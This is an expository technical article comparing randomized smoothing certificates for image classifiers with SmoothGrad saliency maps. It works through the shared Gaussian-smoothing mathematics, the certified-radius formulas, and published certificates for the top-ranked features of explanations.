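# Gaussian smoothing for certified predictions and for explanations: what they share and where they diverge

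## Two uses of Gaussian noise: certifying a prediction and drawing a saliency map

In machine learning, Gaussian smoothing means adding random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to an input many times, running a model on each noisy copy, and averaging the results. Randomized smoothing uses it to prove that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's prediction, while SmoothGrad uses it to produce a cleaner picture of which parts of the input influenced the prediction. The two techniques appeared within about a year of each other, in 2017 and 2018. Researchers disagree about whether randomized smoothing's proofs can extend to SmoothGrad's pictures, and the answer matters to anyone who has to judge a model by its explanations.

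### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one class, such as "gazelle" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and returning the class with the highest score. The scores may be logits, which can be any size, or probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Both are soft scores, meaning they vary continuously as the image changes, whereas the returned class is a hard choice that either stays the same or switches to another class.

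A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks (the standard design for images)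 with random weights have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d numbers, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square value of a single entry, so a change spread over the whole image can flip the class even though its total length is comparable to the brightness of one typical pixel. One step of gradient descent is enough to find such a change. The theorem covers untrained networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions, so it doesn't directly apply to deployed classifiers, but it does suggest that bad training data are not the root cause of adversarial examples.

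Defences came quickly, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes this "arms race" as the reason researchers turned to certified robustness, meaning a proof that the output stays reliable for every perturbation within a stated limit. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) calls randomized smoothing the most popular technique of this kind.

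### Randomized smoothing, step by step

The method starts from any existing model, the base classifier f, and builds a second one from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. A class's vote share is the fraction of noisy copies that f assigns to that class.

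Voting helps because a small change to x can shift the vote shares only a little. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves x a short way, the new cloud still overlaps the old one almost completely, so f classifies nearly the same population of images. According to Rose and Oprea, the stability comes from averaging and from how consistent f is around the input, regardless of the continuity properties of f itself.

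Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the practical procedure estimates them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter do it as follows:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run f on each, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many f assigns to the candidate.
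3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound pA: a figure that the candidate's true vote share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If pA is above one half, return the candidate together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, that is, decline to give any guarantee for this input.

The two batches have to be separate because a class that comes first in a small sample has often done so partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. The procedure sets pB = 1 − pA, as though a single runner-up had received all the remaining votes.

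Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes. Finding only the smoothed classifier's prediction requires far fewer noisy copies and a test of whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images; with 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Ordinary training never shows a network heavily noisy images, so practitioners usually train the base classifier f on images with Gaussian noise of the same scale as the noise used for smoothing.

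### The certified radius

The theorem behind step 4 gives the distance within which g provably returns the same class. If the winning class has a vote share of at least pA and every other class has at most pB, then no perturbation with ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the prediction of g. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the other way: Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with probability p below it. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

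If σ = 0.25 and the winner's share is at least 0.99, the rivals' share is at most 0.01, and R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. The values of R for other vote shares at the same noise scale are as follows.

| Lower bound on the winner's vote share | Φ⁻¹ | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
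| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 0.93 |

An ℓ2 distance of 0.58 is enough to change one pixel value by 148 of the 255 steps between black and white, or a hundred values by about 15 steps each. On an image with 150,000 values, noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, more than 150 times that of the adversarial change it protects against.

The bound in the formula depends on the sample size as well as the classifier. If 99 of 100 copies vote for the winner, the 99.9% lower bound on its share is about 0.91 and the radius is about 0.34. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.57. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here. In practice, a larger radius requires a larger σ, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

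The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose f assigns a share pA of the noisy copies of x to class A, and an attacker then moves the input by δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A as long as f assigns more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ to A. Since pA is the only known fact about f, the proof considers the worst f compatible with it, which is the one that assigns the fewest noisy copies of x + δ to A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on hypothesis testing, this f assigns A to the points where the ratio of the noise density around x + δ to the noise density around x is lowest. For two Gaussians of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far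 side.

If a share pA of the original cloud falls in class A, that boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the input by δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). The general formula gives the same bound when pB = 1 − pA, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). It has two terms because the proof for many classes applies the argument once to the winning class and once to a rival.

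Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight in the narrow sense that, for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier satisfies the same vote-share bounds but has a smoothed version whose prediction changes. No proof can therefore certify a larger radius from those bounds alone. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the true distance to the decision boundary, so a perturbation just longer than R can change the prediction. A neural network is not linear, and its smoothed version may be robust beyond R.

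Two earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same construction. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used a technique from database privacy, where added noise ensures that altering one record barely changes the distribution of outputs. They treated the pixels of an image as the records, and theirs was the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved the bound using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the worked example above, where the tight radius is 0.58, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of about 0.14 for the same classifier, and that of Li and colleagues about 0.48.

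This kind of certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. A company that computes certificates for g and then deploys f has no guarantee for the model its customers use. The certificate also doesn't imply that the prediction is correct, since g can be wrong throughout a large ball.

### SmoothGrad, step by step

A saliency map scores each input feature by its influence on the prediction. For an image, the map is usually a second image in which influential pixels are bright. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient version for deep image classifiers. It starts with a simple case in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum across all images, but very close to a particular image a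 weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all of these derivatives in a single pass. The map takes their absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channels at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel therefore moves the score more than the same change to a dim one. The method needs a soft score because the hard choice of class is constant nearly everywhere, so its gradient there is zero.

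Such maps do tend to brighten around the object in question, but they are speckled, with isolated bright pixels that look random to a human eye. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a remedy that takes a few lines of code:

1. Choose a noise scale σ and a number of copies n (a few dozen will do).
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to the image to make each copy.
3. Compute the gradient map of the same class score at every copy.
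4. Average the n maps, pixel by pixel.

If M(x) is the gradient map at x, the result is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The same procedure also works with other gradient-based methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that training the network on noisy images sharpened the maps further.

They conjecture that the speckle may arise because the derivative of the class score fluctuates sharply over very small distances, so that a raw map shows "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". Ordinary training does not push a network towards smooth derivatives, and networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have derivatives that jump at some points. If these fluctuations cause the speckle, the derivative's average over a small neighbourhood should be more informative than its value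 at any single point.

As evidence, Smilkov and colleagues moved one image a short way along a random direction, so short that the start and end points look identical, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the path. It swung widely relative to the largest derivative in the whole image, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. This shows that derivatives can fluctuate, but not that the fluctuations are meaningless, which is the part of the conjecture that would justify averaging them away. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, and that the smoothed maps might look sharper for another reason, such as noise acting differently on different textures. They had no ground truth for what a correct map looks like, so they judged the results by eye, inspecting 200 images.

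### Maps that change while the prediction stays

An attacker can exploit the same jumpiness. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for perturbations that change the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They limited how much any pixel value could change, took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the original map and the new one, and kept the most different result that left the label unchanged. One variant lowers the saliency of the features that ranked highest, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates saliency in a region the attacker has picked. In one case the network still correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the saliency maps highlighted a cloud above the truck.

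Plain gradients and two refinements, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, all proved vulnerable to attack on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. The baseline without an attacker is perhaps more telling. Every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 steps of 255, and the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. The maps mostly kept their overall shape under this noise, so a viewer would notice much less change than the overlap figure suggests, but deliberate attacks did far more damage.

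A small input perturbation δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a linear model, H is zero, so the saliency map doesn't change. When the score is curved, tiny changes to many pixels can add up if their effects on the gradient align, and more pixels allow a larger total effect. In deep networks, the direction that most disturbs the map generally differs from the one that most disturbs the prediction, so a stable label is no evidence that the explanation is stable.

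In Ghorbani and colleagues' view, the fragility of saliency maps comes from the network, not the saliency method. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a given input, and perturbing the input changes that sensitivity. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fluctuations are noise that averaging should remove. The fragility is also a practical problem, because a doctor might use a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy, and an invisible change to the image could alter the map. Ghorbani and colleagues asked how explanations might be defended against attack. Certified predictions appeared at about the same time, so the natural next idea was to certify explanations too.

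SmoothGrad and randomized smoothing draw noisy copies of an input in the same way, but SmoothGrad, as originally published, offers no certificate. Randomized smoothing averages the classifier's votes on the copies to get a class and a radius within which that prediction holds, with a stated chance of error. SmoothGrad averages the gradients into a saliency map but doesn't calculate how far the input can move before the map changes.

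## The mathematics the two methods share, and where it stops

If a model outputs a soft score, averaging its gradients over noisy copies of the input gives exactly the gradient of the averaged score, so a SmoothGrad map is the ordinary saliency map of a smoothed model. Randomized smoothing differs because its certificates average votes instead of scores, and a vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it gives no information. The bound used to certify smoothed predictions also usually guarantees the stability of a smoothed gradient over a much shorter distance than that of a smoothed prediction.

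### The gradient identity

Let f be a soft score for one class, and let f̄ be its average over Gaussian noise:

f̄(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where E stands for the average over all draws of the noise. The gradient of f̄ then satisfies

∇f̄(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

Given unlimited noisy copies, SmoothGrad computes the average gradient in the middle. This equals ∇f̄ because moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so averaging the slopes at the copies gives the slope of the average. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this result in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*: a model's SmoothGrad map is the plain saliency map of the Gaussian-smoothed model.

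The noise-weighted average on the right contains no derivative of f. To derive it, we write f̄(x) as the integral of f(t) q(t − x) over all t, where q is the density of the noise. Only q depends on x, and differentiating a Gaussian density with respect to its centre multiplies it by (t − x)/σ². Since t − x is the noise ε, the result is the average of ε f(x + ε), divided by σ². Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use both equalities and attribute the right-hand one to Stein's lemma. With f(x) = x² in one dimension, all three expressions give 2x.

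In the noise-weighted average, a pixel gets a positive entry if copies in which it is brighter tend to score higher. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, express each entry as the covariance between the pixel and the score, divided by σ², which is also the slope that least-squares regression would find. They conclude that SmoothGrad converges to the same map as a variant of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs on altered inputs. A SmoothGrad map therefore lists the weights of the linear model that best fits the score over the whole noise distribution.

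The expressions agree on average but can give very different results with few copies. Salman and colleagues tried using the noise-weighted average to attack smoothed classifiers and found it weak, probably because its variance is too high. For an image of 150,000 values at σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 97, so a single term ε f/σ² can have a length of about 1,550. The lemma below implies that the gradient of a smoothed score between 0 and 1 is never longer than 1.6, so these terms must almost entirely cancel when averaged. Averaging backpropagated gradients avoids this problem because each copy supplies a slope for every pixel at once. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of copies required for SmoothGrad grows with the square of the largest gradient, but only logarithmically with the number of features.

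### Absolute values and squares

The identity concerns signed derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues average them with their signs, but they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a ball has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) write in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that people typically take the absolute value after averaging. This discards only the sign, so the brightness of each pixel is still the exact steepness of f̄ in that pixel.

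Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity, because an average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of an average. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) write SmoothGrad in this form in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and point out the problem. Suppose the score zigzags as one pixel brightens, with slopes of +1 and −1 that alternate over distances much shorter than σ. The smoothed score is then almost flat in that pixel, and the signed average is close to 0. The average of the absolute values is 1, so a pixel that hardly matters to the smoothed model may be among the brightest on the map.

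Another common variant squares the derivatives before averaging them, which has a similar effect. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the squared map adds back the local fluctuation that Smilkov and colleagues suspected was meaningless. A related method, VarGrad, displays only the variance. All of these maps can look alike, so anyone who wants to treat a SmoothGrad map as the gradient of a smoothed model needs to know at which step the software averaged.

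### A step function separates scores from votes

The second difference is in what the methods average over the noise. Take a base classifier with a single feature x, where f = 1 (a vote for the class) if x > 0 and f = 0 otherwise. The derivative of f is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it doesn't exist. A noisy copy has probability zero of landing exactly there, so SmoothGrad returns zero for this f, however many copies it averages.

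The vote share, however, is the probability that x + ε is positive, which is Φ(x/σ). Its slope is φ(x/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve). At x = 0 and σ = 0.25 the slope is about 1.6, so moving x by 0.01 changes the vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Unlike the average gradient, the noise-weighted average E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ² gives this slope correctly, because it never differentiates f.

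The identity therefore needs a condition that rules out jumps. One sufficient condition is that, near any point, f changes by at most some fixed multiple of the distance moved, and its gradient doesn't grow too fast far away. The logits and probabilities of ReLU networks meet this condition. Read literally, the conditions in Agarwal and colleagues and in Sarpong and Commey would allow the step function, for which the identity is false.

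A score that is merely steep satisfies the identity, but averaging its gradient over a sample of noisy copies can still give a poor estimate. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a function that climbs from 0 to 1 in a very narrow band. Suppose the gradient is 2N inside the band and zero outside, and that a noisy copy lands in the band with probability 1/(2N). The average gradient is then 1, but with N copies there is a better than even chance that all of them miss the band and the estimate is zero. A few dozen copies therefore give a less reliable estimate of the smoothed gradient as a soft score becomes more like a vote.

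Standard certificates average the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input, so SmoothGrad applied to a network's score is not the gradient of the certified classifier. The gradient of the vote share depends only on the position and orientation of the base classifier's decision boundary within the noise distribution. The gradient of the averaged score includes the score's slope at every noisy input, even where the score rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and no vote changes. A feature that makes the network more confident without changing its decision can therefore stand out on the SmoothGrad map but be absent from the gradient of the vote share.

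Some papers do not make this distinction. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) invokes randomized smoothing, then uses the equivalence between SmoothGrad and the saliency map of a smoothed model to argue that SmoothGrad approximates the direction of the nearest decision boundary. The paper defines f as the score before it becomes a probability, so the smoothed model in this equivalence is a smoothed score, not the classifier that Cohen and colleagues certify.

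In practice, both gradients often seem to point in useful directions. Salman and colleagues attacked the averaged probability, whose gradient exists, and the resulting adversarial examples also worked well against the averaged vote. After training on such examples, the model correctly classified 56% of ImageNet images with a certified radius of about 0.5, up from 49%. These results show that the gradient of the averaged probability carries information about the vote, but they don't show that the two gradients rank individual pixels alike.

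### The lemma that both kinds of certificate use

One result covers votes and scores equally. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let h̄ be its average over Gaussian noise. Then for every change δ to the input,

|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

The function h can be a vote, a probability or one entry of a saliency map rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it may jump. Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues proved the lemma independently in 2019. The proof by Salman and colleagues relies on the noise-weighted average:

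1. Choose a direction u of length 1 and let z = u·ε/σ, the noise along that direction, which is a standard normal variable. By the noise-weighted formula, the slope of h̄ in direction u is E[z h(x + ε)]/σ.
2. Let p = h̄(x). Among all functions with average p, the steepest is the function h* that equals 1 where z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere. The product (h* − h)(z + Φ⁻¹(p)) is never negative, since its two factors always have the same sign or vanish. Because h* and h have the same average, it follows that E[z h*] ≥ E[z h].
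3. For h*, the average E[z h*] works out to φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The gradient of h̄ is therefore never longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
4. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(h̄) is the slope of h̄ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is at most 1/σ at every point. Over a distance ‖δ‖ the total change is at most ‖δ‖/σ.

Levine, Singla and Feizi reach the same result by replacing h with a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability h. The coin's vote share is h̄, so Cohen and colleagues' argument for votes applies directly.

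If the winning class has vote share pA and a rival has pB, a perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of the rival's share by at most the same amount. The winner stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which is equivalent to ‖δ‖ < R, where R is the certified radius.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes large radii possible. A vote share can change at a rate of up to 0.4/σ, and a proof that used only this limit could never certify a radius of more than about 1.25σ, or 0.31 at σ = 0.25. But a share near 1 cannot fall that fast at first, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this. With a share of 0.99 and the same σ, the lemma certifies a radius of 0.58.

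The lemma also makes it possible to certify the average probability instead of the vote share, which avoids the step-function problem. The resulting classifier's exact gradient is SmoothGrad on the probability, but its certified radius is smaller when the network is unsure. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to the winning class on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and 100,000 copies certify a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25, whereas an average probability of 0.7 certifies only 0.13. The lemma doesn't apply to logits, because they have no fixed range.

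### How far the map itself can move

The lemma limits how much a smoothed score can change, but an explanation made from gradients needs a limit on how much the gradient can change. The same technique provides one. Differentiating the noise density twice shows that the curvature of h̄ in direction u is E[(z² − 1) h(x + ε)]/σ². This is largest when h equals 1 wherever z² exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the average is then 2φ(1), or about 0.484. The opposite choice gives −0.484. A perturbation δ therefore changes the gradient of a smoothed score between 0 and 1 by at most

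0.484 ‖δ‖/σ².

Wang and colleagues prove a looser bound of 2F/σ² per unit of distance, where F is the largest absolute value of the score. For a probability, this is about four times the tighter bound. For scores with a bounded gradient but no fixed range, Agarwal and colleagues show that the bound is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ. None of these bounds includes the number of pixels.

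The following comparison of this limit with the gradient's length is a new calculation from the bounds above, not a published result. At σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 0.99, step 3 of the proof caps the gradient's length at 0.0267/0.25, or about 0.107. The curvature bound allows the gradient to change by 7.74 per unit of distance. This bound therefore allows a change as long as the gradient itself once the input has moved by 0.107/7.74, or about 0.014. The prediction is guaranteed not to change up to a distance of 0.58, about 42 times as far.

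That figure is somewhat too pessimistic about the map, because the constant 0.484 ignores the vote share. Where 99% of copies agree, the smoothed score cannot curve as sharply as that constant allows. Taking the vote share into account, both at x and along the way, raises the distance from 0.014 to about 0.07, which is still only an eighth of the certified radius. The table gives this tighter estimate for several vote shares, all at σ = 0.25.

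| Vote share | Certified radius of the prediction | Greatest possible length of the gradient | Distance at which the gradient could have changed by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.107 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

As the vote becomes more decisive, the guaranteed distance grows for the prediction and shrinks for the map. The map's guarantee extends farther than the prediction's only when the vote is close. Adding more noise doesn't change this by itself, because both distances are proportional to σ at a given vote share.

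The vote share can fall from 0.99 to just above 0.5 without changing the class label. A gradient has no such margin, so almost any change to the input alters it. An input with a very high vote share is also near a maximum of the smoothed score, where the gradient is small and its direction can change greatly within a short distance.

Suppose, for example, that only two pixels matter, and the class score is 1 inside a circle of radius 0.76 in the plane of their values, dropping steeply but continuously to 0 outside it. With σ = 0.25, about 99% of the noisy copies of the circle's centre land inside. By symmetry, the smoothed score falls off equally in all directions, so its gradient always points towards the centre. The gradient therefore lies entirely in the horizontal pixel at an input 0.005 to the right of the centre, and entirely in the vertical pixel at an input 0.005 above it. These two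 inputs are 0.007 apart and each has a certified radius of about 0.58, yet their SmoothGrad maps have no pixel in common. The gradients there are small, about 0.004, but the difference would usually still be visible because software usually rescales saliency maps before displaying them, as Levine and colleagues note.

These are worst cases over all possible models, and real networks may behave much better. When Wang and colleagues attacked the explanations of standard image classifiers, including explanations for 1,000 ImageNet images, smoothed maps held up better on most measures than raw gradients or integrated gradients. However, these results cover only particular attacks. A useful provable guarantee about a map has to cover less than the whole gradient. For example, it could guarantee that most of the top-ranked features stay near the top, which restores a margin.

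### Using the smoothed gradient to certify predictions

Even if the gradient of the vote share is hard to certify, it might help certify the prediction. Cohen and colleagues derive their formula from the worst classifier compatible with the vote share p, which has a single flat boundary. This classifier also has the longest gradient possible for that vote share, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. If the actual gradient is shorter, that classifier is ruled out and the certified radius can grow.

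Two groups worked this out at the same time. In the 2020 paper by Levine and colleagues, the new worst case is a slab, where the winning class occupies a band between two parallel boundaries and rival classes lie on both sides. In the extreme case of a zero gradient, the input lies in the middle of the band, and an attacker who moves towards one boundary benefits from only about half of the opposing votes. By their formula, a zero gradient at σ = 0.25 raises the radius from 0.06 to about 0.17 for a vote share of 0.6, and from 0.58 to about 0.64 for a share of 0.99. Because the bound is tight, these are the largest gains that knowing the gradient can bring. Levine and colleagues present this as a negative result.

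Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, derive the same radius. They find only marginal gains for general ℓ2 perturbations on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, but considerably larger gains for other kinds of perturbation, such as changes confined to the red channel. Because the gradient can be used to identify safer directions, the certified region is no longer a ball, and an attacker restricted to a few directions may not be able to use the weakest one. They also prove that the smoothed vote is so regular that all of its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere, so in principle one could use enough derivatives to find the exact region in which the winning class keeps more than half of the votes.

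The gradient is hard to estimate because backpropagation gives no useful gradient for votes, and the remaining option, the noise-weighted average, has enormous variance. Levine and colleagues estimated only the gradient's length, by multiplying results from pairs of noisy copies. Even on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant gains until they used ten million copies. They then tried a substitute that needs less computation, which evaluates the base classifier at both x + ε and x − ε. If the rival votes come from opposite sides of the input, no single perturbation can move towards all of them. This method scales to ImageNet and enlarges the certificates modestly, mainly for images whose radius was already small.

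Estimating the full gradient of the vote is even harder. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that it requires 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image, whereas SmoothGrad uses about 50 copies to estimate the gradient of the averaged score. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' certification runs, a trillion copies would take about 35 years.

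## The view that certificates carry over: guarantees for the top-ranked features

The ranking of the most important pixels can stay the same when the gradient changes slightly, because those pixels keep their places until others overtake them. Some researchers use this stability to certify explanations. They point out that the smoothing proof works for any function with values between 0 and 1, not just classifiers, so it also covers a saliency map rescaled to that range.

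Levine and colleagues applied the argument in 2019. They treat each entry of the map as a separate function, so the lemma on smoothed functions limits how much each entry can change when the input changes. Their theorem applies to "any bounded saliency function" and makes no assumptions about the network. An earlier certificate by Lee and colleagues gives the distance within which a gradient map stays the same, but it works only for locally linear networks, such as those built from ReLU units.

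Such a proof also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It can help an auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with an image. If the tampering moved the image by no more than the certified distance, the smoothed maps of the original and altered images must share most of their top-ranked features.

### The overlap between two top-K sets

The certificate concerns the top-K overlap, the number of features that are among the K highest entries of both the original map and the map after the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues had used this overlap to measure the damage from their attacks. Finding the smallest overlap that an attacker can cause is probably intractable for a deep network, so Levine and colleagues compute a provable lower bound on it.

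Let m(i) be the i-th largest entry of the smoothed map, and let ρ be the greatest ℓ2 length of the perturbation. At least i of the top K features stay in the top K if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m(i)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ m(2K − i).

By the lemma, each entry can rise or fall by at most ρ/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The gap between two entries can therefore shrink by at most 2ρ/σ, which is why that term appears in the condition. When the condition holds, none of the top i entries can fall below any entry that started in place 2K − i or lower.

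A counting argument proves that at least i of the original top K features stay in the top K. Suppose fewer than i stay. Then at least K − i + 1 features have moved up from below place K, so one of them was originally in place 2K − i + 1 or lower. The condition guarantees that this feature still scores no higher than any of the original top i. Since it is now in the top K, those i features must be there too, which contradicts the assumption. The argument only uses place 2K − i + 1, so the published condition is stricter than necessary by one place, which hardly matters when K is in the thousands.

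Solving the condition for ρ gives ρ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(m(i)) − Φ⁻¹(m(2K − i))). This is the formula for the certified radius of a prediction, with two entries of the map in place of the two vote shares.

### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gets an empty guarantee

Levine and colleagues make the theorem apply to SmoothGrad by taking the absolute value of each gradient and dividing each map by its largest entry before averaging. Even with these changes, the theorem guarantees nothing about the averaged map.

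The first reason is the number of samples. The certificate has to allow for the error of estimating the averages from a sample. With q noisy copies and n entries, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one) puts every estimate within

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q))

of its true value, with probability p. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 inputs, the usual 50 copies and 95% confidence, c is 0.395 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. The error counts once for each of the two entries compared, so they would have to differ by at least 0.79. The number of pixels is not the main problem, because it enters only through a logarithm. Even for a single entry, 50 copies would leave an error of 0.19.

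With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031 and the required gap falls to about 0.06, but the guarantee is still unsatisfactory. For the variant that squares the gradients, the best result was an overlap of 0.00023 of K, or about seven features out of 30,000.

The remaining problem seems to be the rescaling. If a few pixels have very large gradients, dividing by the largest one pushes nearly all the others so close to zero that their differences are smaller than the estimation error. A further experiment by Levine and colleagues supports this explanation. They tried setting low entries to 0 and keeping the rest graded, but this version also guaranteed almost nothing. When they also capped the top 1% of entries at 1, so that a few extreme values no longer set the scale, the guarantee became useful.

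### Sparsifying each map before averaging

Sparsified SmoothGrad, their main solution, discards the sizes of the gradients. For each noisy copy, it sets the top-ranked fraction τ of the entries to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the resulting maps. Each pixel's final value is the share of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top fraction τ. These values are vote shares, as in randomized smoothing, and they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

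The following invented example has five features and K = 3. Each sparsified map marks the top three features, so the values in the last column add up to 3.

| Feature | Average of rescaled gradients | Average of sparsified maps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.13 |

With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.03, 2ρ/σ is 0.24. For a guarantee that two of the top three features stay in the top three, K = 3 and i = 2, so 2K − i = 4 and the condition compares B with D. In the sparsified column, B's value of 0.90 becomes Φ(1.28 − 0.24) = 0.85. This is well above D's 0.48, so the guarantee holds. It holds up to a distance of 0.17, or 0.30 if B is compared with E, as the proof allows. C and D are so close that a change of little more than 0.01 could swap them, so there is no guarantee at ρ = 0.03 that all three features stay.

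In the middle column the features are in the same order, but B and D differ by only 0.03. With 8,192 copies and five features, the estimation error is 0.018 for each entry, so the errors in B and D can together exceed the gap. The certificate then guarantees an overlap of only one feature, which is uninformative because any two sets of three features out of five share at least one.

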